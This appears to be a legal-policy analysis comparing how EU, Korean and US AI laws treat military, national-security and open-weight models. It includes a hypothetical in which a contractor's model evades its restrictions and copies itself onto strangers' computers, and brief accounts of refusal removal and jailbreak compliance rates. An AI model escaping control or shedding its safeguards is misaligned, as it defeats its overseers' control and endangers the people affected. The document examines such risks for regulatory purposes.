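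An agency that escapes the AI Act may still have to follow other EU law. For example, if its system relies on personal data that an internet provider collected, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply, according to Verfassungsblog. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build AI solely for national security to avoid the Act, since a company that sells to both intelligence agencies and the police would need a separate version for each. This is plausible for general software companies, but less so for arms manufacturers, which have few civilian sales to lose.

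### South Korea and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI only if it is both developed and used solely for national defence or national security. A presidential decree specifies which AI qualifies. Because the exemption depends on development as well as use, it should be narrower than the one in the EU AI Act. If an army adopts a commercial chatbot, the EU Act does not apply to the army's use, but the Korean Act, read literally, still does, because the developer did not build the chatbot solely for defence.

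The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely, as the organisation's founding statute does. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

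Vogiatzoglou finds even this hard to justify, since the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. The condition adds little to what states had already promised in human rights treaties, but it makes the AI convention harder for a government to cite as permission to break those promises.

### The American exclusion for federal activity

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, follows SB 53 in excluding "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose the Air Force uses a company's frontier model to plan a strike that kills a hundred enemy soldiers. Without the exclusion, the company might have to treat the strike as a catastrophe to prevent under its safety framework. The exclusion lets the company leave the strike out of its analysis, but the company must still publish a transparency report,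 guard the model against theft and report critical safety incidents.

The exclusion depends on whose activity creates the risk. If thieves steal the model from the company's servers, the risk comes from how the company stored it, and a Pentagon contract doesn't make that storage federal activity. A contractor has a better argument for the exclusion if it trains a model to the Pentagon's specification inside a government building. Even then, a court should hesitate to accept it, because the definition covers only risks from a developer's own work. If contract work counted as federal activity, a developer could avoid analysing a model's dangers by building it under a government contract.

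The word "lawful" narrows the exclusion, because a company could not rely on it if an agency used the model for illegal surveillance. But the company would seldom know enough to judge whether the use was lawful. The word "Federal" also narrows the exclusion, so a company that sells a model to the British army or a state police force has to consider the risks from that customer's use. The exclusion does extend beyond the military. It covers a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private hospital, although the same model could fail in the same way in both.

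A federal agency that trained its own frontier model would probably have no duties under any of these laws. New York and Illinois define developers as nongovernmental persons only. The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which does not clearly cover an intelligence agency, and an agency with no sales would not reach the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. A contractor could therefore have reporting duties for a model that government employees could train without any.

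### Secret deployments and redactions

The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer postpone publishing its transparency report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". The developer would still have to send the report to the regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by the time it supplies the model. It could delay publication until it first deploys the model without such obligations, so the public might never see a report on a model that only intelligence agencies use.

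The bill lists "security" separately from "national security", so the postponement may also cover private deals. A company that gave a dozen banks a model with strong hacking abilities, on condition of confidentiality, could plausibly claim the postponement.

A developer may also redact a published document to protect national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the federal regulator a complete copy. The regulator could therefore check whether the developer was redacting too much on national security grounds. California's SB 53 also permits national security redactions but does not require the developer to send the state the full version, so California would need a reason to investigate before it could check.

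A large developer must still undergo its yearly audit, but it may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes if national security requires it. The bill has no similar national security provision for the licensed organisations that would continuously assess the very largest developers. They are entitled to unredacted material, and the developer may impose restrictions only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer with classified contracts can't lawfully show classified files to people without security clearance. It would have to find an assessor with cleared staff, or accept that the assessor's report would describe the missing access, as the bill requires for any material limitation.

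### Why states can do little about federal AI

State legislatures gave up very little by leaving federal activity out of their AI laws. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which the US Supreme Court bases on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a state may not regulate the federal government directly unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that Maryland could not punish a Post Office driver for lacking a state driving licence. For the same reason, California could not order the Air Force to publish a safety framework.

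Federal contractors have less protection from state law than the federal government itself. A state may not discriminate against the government or the companies it deals with, and in *United States v. Washington* (2022) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at one nuclear site to claim workers' compensation. But a state law that treats federal contractors like everyone else is usually valid, even if it raises the government's costs. SB 53 applies to frontier developers in general, so having a military customer doesn't exempt a company from its duties.

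A state licensing law would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge than a reporting duty, because a reporting duty does not stop the government from buying anything. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court held that Arkansas could not require a licence from a contractor building an air force base, because the state would in effect be reviewing the federal government's choice of contractor. If a state required developers to get its approval before supplying a model, military suppliers would have a good defence.

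Congress faces no such limit and can regulate federal agencies directly. The exclusion in the FRONTIER Act is therefore a policy choice, while the exclusions in the state laws mostly restate what the Constitution already requires.

### A ban that names no military exemption

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It defines this as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary includes no military exemption.

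The bill would also restrict AI well short of superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department.

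The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to a critical article, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). These traits include the ability to automate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Armed forces might want some of these abilities, such as hacking to attack enemy networks.

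The ban would bind the Pentagon if the bill defines "person" to include government agencies. Without such a definition, a court would begin with *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could challenge a patent through a special procedure. The Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" does not include the government unless the statute's text or context shows that Congress meant otherwise. The general federal definition of "person" supports the same reading, since it lists individuals, companies and associations but not government agencies.

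There is a respectable argument that the ban does bind the government. *Return Mail* concerned a right to use a procedure, whereas the ban is a prohibition, and the Court has applied a "no person" prohibition to the government before. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), it held that a law under which "no person" could intercept and disclose telephone calls without permission also bound federal agents. It explained that the presumption that "person" excludes the government protects the government's established powers and prevents absurd results, such as fining a police officer for speeding after a criminal.

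National defence is among the most established government powers, so a court would probably follow *Return Mail*. The penalties in the sponsors' summary support this reading because they don't suit the Department of Defense. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and other entities would face the "corporate death penalty". The words "or entity" help the sponsors somewhat, because an agency is an entity in ordinary speech, but Reason describes the prohibition on precursor traits as applying to a "person".

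A ban that did not cover the government would still restrict the military a great deal, because contractors are legally persons and the American armed forces buy much of their technology from them. Private contractors even run the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. Prosecutors might also try to charge government employees as individuals, though the employees would argue that a law that does not cover the government cannot cover the people who do its work. The Pentagon's safest option would be to build any banned system with its own staff, which would be slow and difficult.

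If Sanders and Casar want to bind the military, the simplest solution is to include it in their bill's definition of "person". The Atomic Energy Act's definition includes most government agencies. A superintelligent system would be no easier to control in a government laboratory than in a company's, so including the government would serve the bill's purpose.

The main objection is that other countries would continue developing superintelligence. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported, and Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. This objection is stronger for the military than for companies, because a country that disarms alone may be unable to defend itself against one that does not. The bill addresses this by making international agreements to ban superintelligence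 a goal of American policy, but its domestic ban would apply even before any were reached.

### Should AI safety laws exempt the military?

The usual argument for exempting military AI from civilian AI laws is that it has to stay secret, civilian regulators lack the competence to oversee it, and other law already governs what armed forces do. If all three premises are true, the exemption is justified.

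Some information about military models should not be published, because an enemy who learned which tests a model had failed would know how to attack it. But this is a reason to withhold documents from the public, not to exempt developers from their duties. The FRONTIER Act's postponed reports and redactions show that a law can keep information secret and still inform a regulator. A supporter of the exemption could reply that every additional official who sees a secret may leak it, and that a regulator's collection of such reports would attract spies. These risks are real but should be manageable when only a few companies submit reports.

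Whether a civilian regulator is competent to oversee military AI depends on what it has to decide. A Commerce Department official is a poor judge of whether an army needs a particular system in wartime, and people could die while the army waits for approval. That is a reason not to apply a licensing system like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill to the military. It is a much weaker reason to exempt the military from existing laws, which mostly require developers to describe their precautions and report accidents. Whether thieves can copy a model, or whether it evades its operators' control, is much the same technical question for an army as for a bank. Armies also often use the same technology as businesses. Research that Vogiatzoglou cites in Verfassungsblog found that useful AI typically starts with commercial providers before reaching military systems.

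The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which limits the EU's competence, or legal authority, to regulate it. This explains why the EU exempted national security from its AI law, but it doesn't show that military AI is safe without regulation. Each member state could pass its own law on military AI.

The EU officially justifies the military part of the AI Act's exclusion by saying that other law governs military AI. A recital to the Act calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The claim that other law governs military AI is partly right. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain, whatever weapon an army uses. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether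 each new weapon would be lawful to use.

Governments, however, have barely begun to write specific rules for AI weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty, and a UN decision in November 2026 did not produce one. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Until such rules exist, the exemption relies largely on general principles written before AI weapons existed.

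Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave most of the gap created by military exemptions. It would govern how machines select and attack targets, but it would probably not cover a model that summarises intercepted messages or require an army to report the theft of its model. AI safety laws deal largely with accidents and thefts that can happen in peacetime, and the law of war has little to do with these.

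National rules may fill some of the gap, but they can be weak. In March 2026, US Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to turn two Defense Department guidelines into law, according to Townhall's *Lawmaker Introduces Measure to Restrict Military Artificial Intelligence Tech* (2026). One bars AI from deciding by itself to kill a target, and the other bars the military from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The need for a bill suggests that the guidelines don't already have the force of law, and a department can usually rewrite its own guidelines without asking Congress.

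Together, the three premises support keeping military information from the public and keeping civilian regulators out of decisions about fighting, but not the EU's complete exclusion. Under that exclusion, a private company that loses a dangerous military model has no duty under the AI Act to tell anyone.

### One model for an army and a hospital

Suppose a company sells the same diagnostic AI system to civilian hospitals and to an army for treating soldiers in the field. The EU AI Act covers the system because of the hospital sales, so the company must comply even though the army is also a customer. The Act does not restrict the army's use of the system.

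If the system misjudges blood loss and a soldier dies, the company probably has no duty to report the death under the Act, because the exclusion covers the army's use. But the hospitals have the same system with the same defect. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct it once the provider has reason to think it breaks the rules, wherever the provider learned of the problem. When the high-risk duties take effect, the company should therefore have to repair the hospitals' version, even if its contract with the army forbids it to explain why. A sensible company would negotiate permission to disclose safety defects before signing that contract.

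The FRONTIER Act would apply if the system ran on the company's own frontier model. If the army received the model first, under a secrecy agreement, the company could postpone its transparency report. The report would be due when the first hospital received the model, unless the hospital had signed a similar agreement for security reasons. The company could redact details of the army's use from the report, but it would have to publish the rest.

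### An intelligence contractor that loses control

In a hypothetical case, a contractor trains a frontier model for an intelligence agency and runs it on the contractor's servers. The model gets around its restrictions and copies itself to strangers' computers, but nobody is hurt.

The contractor would probably have nothing to report under the EU's AI Act, because the system had only a national security purpose and the exclusion covers private companies too. A lawyer for the strangers whose computers the model escaped to could argue that the exclusion ended with the escape, since the model no longer served national security there. That would make sense as policy, but the Act regulates people who market, supply or use AI, and nobody chose to use the model on those computers.

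California, New York and Illinois would not require a report either, because nobody was hurt. They would require one if the model later disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient died. The exclusion for federal activity would not remove this duty, because the duty to report a loss of control does not depend on catastrophic risk. The contractor would then have to tell the state about a secret programme, but federal secrecy law overrides conflicting state law, so the contractor could probably report only the unclassified facts.

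The FRONTIER Act is stricter. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it confidentially to the Under Secretary. This is the best result of the three for safety, but it makes secrets harder to protect, because state attorneys general may opt in to receive incident reports and the reporting provisions do not treat classified incidents separately. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules for sending the reports securely, and those rules would have to keep secrets from officials without clearance.

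Most contractors run copies of frontier models that other companies trained. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report applies to the developer, and only once the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. If a contractor lost control of another company's model on a classified network, the contractor would have no duty to report under this provision. Secrecy rules might also stop it from telling the developer, who then might never learn enough to have to report. Congress could close this gap by requiring anyone who operates a frontier model for the government to report a loss of control to an official with the necessary clearance.

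## How AI laws treat open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The EU AI Act excuses many developers of such models from some paperwork, but not the developers of the most capable ones. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no exemption for open weights. Publishing a frontier model's weights triggers duties under both laws.

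### Open weights and open-source software

Open-source software comes with source code that programmers can read, and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading them. Many companies publish a model's weights but keep the training code and data secret. People who download such a model can run it and retrain it, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on.

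Open weights don't always come with an open licence. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models let most people use the weights for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission. In the EU, a condition like this can disqualify a developer from the open-source exemption.

### Free AI systems in the EU

Article 2(12) of the AI Act, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under its prohibitions, or have transparency duties under Article 50, as chatbots do. The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

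The exemption in Article 2(12) has less effect than it seems to, because the Act places few duties on the systems it covers. A volunteer who releases a photo-sorting program under a free licence is exempt, but would have had almost no duties without the exemption. A program for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so the exemption doesn't cover it even if its licence is free. For this reason, Wernick and Meding warn researchers not to rely on the exemption. They add that not every model on GitHub has a free licence, and that computer scientists find it hard to license their work correctly.

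Article 2(12) also covers only systems, not models. General-purpose models have their own rules.

### Partial relief for general-purpose models

The European Commission (2025) normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. At $2 an hour for a fast chip, that much training costs about $140,000, so a hobbyist who trains a small model has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

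Under the European Commission's *Article 53* (the official text as amended in July 2026), developers who publish a larger model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or supply documentation to companies that build the model into products. Article 54(6) also exempts them from having a representative in the EU if they are based outside it.

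These developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training data and cooperate with regulators. The Commission kept the copyright and training-data duties because published weights reveal little about what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

That reasoning also casts some doubt on the exemption. The technical documentation covers how the developer tested the model and what it found, which the weights don't reveal either. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they won't know which of the developer's tests the model failed.

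### Which licences qualify

The Commission set out the licence and payment conditions in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

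| Licence term or business practice | Does the developer keep the relief? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Extra permission above a certain number of users | No |
| Proportionate ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety | Yes |
| Free download, with optional paid support | Yes |
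| Access only through the developer's own website, which shows paid advertisements | No |
| Collecting downloaders' personal data for anything except security | No |

Meta's Llama 3 licence would not qualify for the exemption because it includes a condition on numbers of users. A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers should qualify, provided customers can use the free version instead.

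The guidelines are not entirely consistent about safety terms. One paragraph allows restrictions on use only if they ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms. A later paragraph permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" that are proportionate and non-discriminatory. The later paragraph should prevail because it is more specific, so a developer could probably forbid people to use its model to design weapons. Developers may also verify who is downloading the weights, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

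Wernick and Meding, writing a month before the guidelines came out, suggested that researchers reduce their legal risk by allowing access only for research, though they acknowledged that this idea suits general-purpose models poorly. A university that followed the suggestion with such a model would now lose the relief in Article 53(2) because of the ban on research-only licences.

### When the relief ends

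A developer loses all of this relief if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then write the documentation, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, even if the model is free. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, so the presumption applies to it.

Other strong open-weight models took much less computing. A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is six times the number of parameters active at a time, multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled leading closed models in January 2025, was built on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. R1 came with a free licence, so DeepSeek could probably claim the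 relief unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

Some duties for systemic risk are hard to perform once a model's weights are public. The provider must keep reducing risks throughout the model's life, but it can't fix copies on other people's computers. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, which works for a model on the provider's own servers. If the weights have been published, a recall could do little more than stop the provider from offering new downloads.

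### Publishing weights under the American laws

The California Legislature defined "deploy" in SB 53 as giving outsiders a frontier model to use, change, copy or combine with other programs. Publishing weights fits this definition at least as well as selling access does, because people who have only bought access can't copy the model. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

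Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act prohibits developers from publishing weights. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a company that has promised not to release a model with certain abilities must keep that promise or change the framework and explain why. A company whose framework doesn't mention open release has more freedom to publish weights.

Some duties no longer apply once a developer publishes a model's weights. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it protects "unreleased" weights from theft, and the FRONTIER Act's equivalent requirement covers "nonpublic" weights. This is sensible, since weights that anyone can download for free don't need protection from theft, but it means a developer could end its security duties for a model by publishing the weights.

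The incident rules fit published weights badly. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, though SB 53 also requires a death or injury. Suppose a company's licence forbids users to remove the model's safeguards, and a user removes them and posts the result online. The modification is unauthorised in the ordinary sense, so the company might have to report it under the FRONTIER Act within 72 hours of learning of it. If the licence permitted any change, there would be nothing to report. Congress probably didn't intend reporting to depend on the licence, and limiting the provision to weights that the developer keeps secret would avoid this.

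The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, treats the publication of model weights more strictly than SB 53 in one respect. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. In that case, a company that had sold access to a model for a year would need a new transparency report before publishing the weights. SB 53 also requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but doesn't define the phrase, so the company could argue that publishing unchanged weights isn't a modification.

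The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a dangerous frontier model. These orders would also cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned copies, copies merged with other models, and copies compressed to run on cheaper computers. An order would also cover a new model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, but only if its developer made it after the Secretary served the order.

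### When a model's answers count as public information

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude publicly accessible information only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so information available only from an open-weight model doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

Suppose a company's frontier model explains how to make a nerve agent, and the same explanation is available from an open-weight model but not from any book or website. Under SB 53, the company can't use the exclusion. Otherwise, one careless release would excuse every later developer from considering the same danger. The company could still argue that its model doesn't "materially contribute" to the harm, because a criminal could have used the open-weight model instead. That argument has some force if the two models are equally easy to use, but much less if the company's model also corrects the criminal's mistakes.

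The FRONTIER Act is less clear because its weapons clause also refers to public availability, but without the same limit. The clause covers only "assistance that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a free model is publicly available, so its own model's help falls outside the clause and the exclusion never matters. The drafting history may explain the mismatch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft that preceded the bill, already limited its weapons clause to help that isn't publicly available, but had no exclusion for public information. The July bill added cyber weapons to the clause and adopted California's exclusion, but kept the clause's wording on public availability. Congress could fix this by adding the words "from a source other than a foundation model" to the clause.

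Neither text covers answers that people copy elsewhere. If someone posts the nerve agent explanation on a forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a model. A court that considered the rule's purpose would probably disagree, but a developer might be unable to tell where the post came from.

### California's earlier attempt

California considered much stricter rules in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that June. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 additional operations. Anyone who did that much fine-tuning became the developer of the new version.

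Below that amount, a modified copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. Before releasing a model, the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Derivatives included copies from which someone else had removed the safeguards, so a developer that published its weights would have needed safeguards that survived tampering, or good reason to think that the model was harmless without them.

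The bill made some allowance for open weights. Its shutdown requirement would have covered only the copies that developers controlled, and the committee assured open-source programmers that their downloads "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The board overseeing the law would also have included a member of the open-source community.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the duties for derivatives but kept a computing threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need more legislation. Many open-weight models fit at least one of these descriptions.

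### A model that two companies trained

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Birch, an unrelated company, downloads them and trains the model further with 3 × 10^25 operations. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, slightly more than the American threshold, but neither company used that much on its own.

| Law | Alder | Birch |
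|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not a frontier developer | Probably not a frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Not a frontier developer | Probably a frontier developer |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk | Provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk |
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Under SB 53, Birch's model is a frontier model, because the law counts computing power from both the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Birch used less than a third of that amount. The better reading is therefore that the model has no frontier developer, so nobody has a duty to report on it. The state could reply that the threshold includes the original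 run, so Birch in effect used Alder's computing power by building on its model. That reading is possible, but it strains the word "used".

Two companies could exploit this gap by agreeing to divide a training run. New York may be able to respond by treating companies that act together as a single developer. That wouldn't help in the original example, because Alder had never heard of Birch.

The FRONTIER Act omits California's phrase "the person has used". It covers any entity that "has trained" a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications in "subsection (l)". No such subsection exists, but the drafters evidently meant the twelfth definition, which counts computing in almost the same way as SB 53. Birch is a frontier developer if "using" refers to all the computing behind the model, but nobody is if it refers only to what Birch did itself. The first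 reading seems better, since the twelfth definition describes Birch's situation exactly and the drafters left out the California wording that would have excluded it.

Under that reading, a two-person start-up would have "trained" a frontier model even if it only spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model that had already taken 3 × 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a transparency report before deploying the result, because this duty has no revenue test. The start-up could argue that adjusting a model isn't training it, but the bill counts fine-tuning as part of training. Congress should set a minimum for later modifications, as SB 1047 did.

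The EU handles this problem best. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Birch used 37.5 percent, so it counts as a provider. Because Alder's model took more than 10^25 operations to train, both companies presumably have the duties for systemic risk, although Birch's technical documentation need cover only its changes. If Birch couldn't find out or estimate how much computing Alder used, the threshold would drop to a third of 10^25 operations, and Birch used about nine times that much.

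Even here the answer depends on the provider's estimate of training computation, for which the Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error. If Alder's true figure were above 9 × 10^25, Birch's share would be less than a third.

### How dangerous are open weights?

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. For a closed model they can also add filters and watch for misuse, but people who run open weights themselves can turn the filters off. They can also easily remove the refusals. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov describes removing them from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single chip.

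The EU's one-third rule would almost never apply to this kind of change. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second does at most 1.8 × 10^18 in 30 minutes. Training that Llama model took about 6 × 10^24, so removing the refusals took less than a millionth of the computation that would normally make someone a provider. The rule is only an indication, and the Commission could still decide that the change significantly altered the model's systemic risk. The guidelines also treat only large modifications as ones the original developer can't reasonably foresee, which implies that it should plan for small changes like this one.

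A model without refusals is dangerous only if it has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tested for these before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and a programming environment for the hacking tasks. The modified gpt-oss was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The modified gpt-oss was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

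This is a good test because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into, not just how the model behaves on release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Developers might do better to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million word fragments, meant to teach them this knowledge. Filtering worked over ten times better than earlier methods. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. They were also small, so it isn't clear how well filtering works for a large model that can infer what its developers removed.

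Open-weight models also differ in how reliably they refuse malicious requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so open weights alone don't explain the difference. The difference matters less for a determined attacker, who can retrain either open-weight model.

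The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, says that people can use open weights where nobody monitors them, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. It also acknowledges that open weights greatly benefit research and people with few resources.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, based on how long open models took to match closed ones on a score that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. The delay gives governments and companies a little time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. But a closed model's dangerous abilities are likely to be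 freely available within a year.

### Should open-weight models be exempt?

Open weights let researchers look inside a model, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. Volkov's experiment, for example, depended on having the weights. These benefits are a reason to let developers publish weights, but a duty to write a transparency report doesn't stop them from doing so. The benefits would support an exemption only from rules that prevented release, such as a licensing requirement.

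Open weights also help competition, since a small company can build on a free model without depending on a rival. Recital 102 of the AI Act mentions similar benefits for research and growth. But the developers of open models are often very large firms, such as Meta and Alibaba, so an exemption for open weights would spare Meta duties that a much smaller company with a closed model would still have. Lawmakers can help small companies more directly by exempting modest changes to someone else's model, as the Commission's one-third rule does.

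Protecting volunteers is a better reason to relax the rules. They have no lawyers, and many would stop sharing their work if they had to document each upload. A Commission spokesperson said that the guidelines aim to keep the burden on "true open source models" to a minimum, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. However, volunteers mostly modify models that others have trained and seldom train large ones from scratch. Renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and anyone who can pay that can also pay someone to write a report. Volunteers therefore need protection from wording like the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer.

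Recital 102 also treats free and open-source models as highly transparent because anyone can examine them. This is partly true, since outsiders find problems in these models that a company might have missed or hidden. But they find those problems after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

Nobody can recall published weights, and for the most capable models this seems decisive. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter or switch it off the same day. With open weights, the assessment before release is the last one that can change the outcome. A law that exempted the developer from this assessment would remove it where it matters most. The EU is therefore right to deny its open-weight exemptions to models with systemic risk, although a computing threshold is a rough way to identify them.

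One serious reply is that strict rules at home achieve little if developers elsewhere publish equally capable weights.

### Weights published abroad

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a frontier model's weights on its own website and on an American one, and the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against the model under the FRONTIER Act. The Act covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include the Chinese company. But in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a statute doesn't apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates that it does, and that a general reference to foreign commerce isn't enough. A court would therefore be more likely to uphold the order against the company's distribution in the United States than against anything it did in China. Even if the order were valid, a company with no American staff or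 property could ignore it.

The order would work better against the American website. It binds anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer, which probably includes a site that hosts the weights on the developer's behalf. The site would have to stop offering the weights, which would slow the model's spread, but people could still download it from China or from each other.

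People who already have a copy are mostly beyond the order's reach. The bill's wording resembles the federal court rule on who must obey an injunction. Judge Learned Hand explained in *Alemite v. Staff* (1930) that a court can't bind "the world at large", only the defendant and those who help the defendant. An American start-up that has already downloaded the weights and now sells a modified version isn't obviously helping the Chinese company. The order would apply to that version but might not bind anyone who controls it.

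The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for the federal government to limit a frontier developer's deployment of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The President might therefore be unable to sanction the Chinese company over such a risk, but could still sanction it for other reasons, such as espionage.

The EU has a more practical approach to foreign models in commercial products. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, and a company builds the model into a product for sale there anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, so it can hold someone within its jurisdiction responsible. Congress could do something similar by extending emergency orders to any business that knowingly offers the suspended model, or a modified copy, to customers in the United States. That would still not cover people who run the weights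 privately, and no order is likely to reach many of them.

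## Research, military and publication exemptions in other regulated fields

Lawmakers had to decide how to treat research, the military and published information long before AI safety laws existed. The rules for chemicals, medicines, nuclear reactors, wildlife and encryption all contain exemptions, but these differ widely. Five questions help to compare them: who decides that an exemption applies, what condition it depends on, how long it lasts, which duties remain, and who checks.

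New York's AI exemption for universities is less demanding than most of the older exemptions in other fields. The work must be academic research, but the university decides for itself whether the exemption applies. The exemption has no time limit and leaves the university with no duties under the law, and nobody checks its use unless the Attorney General has a reason to investigate.

### Research chemicals in the United States

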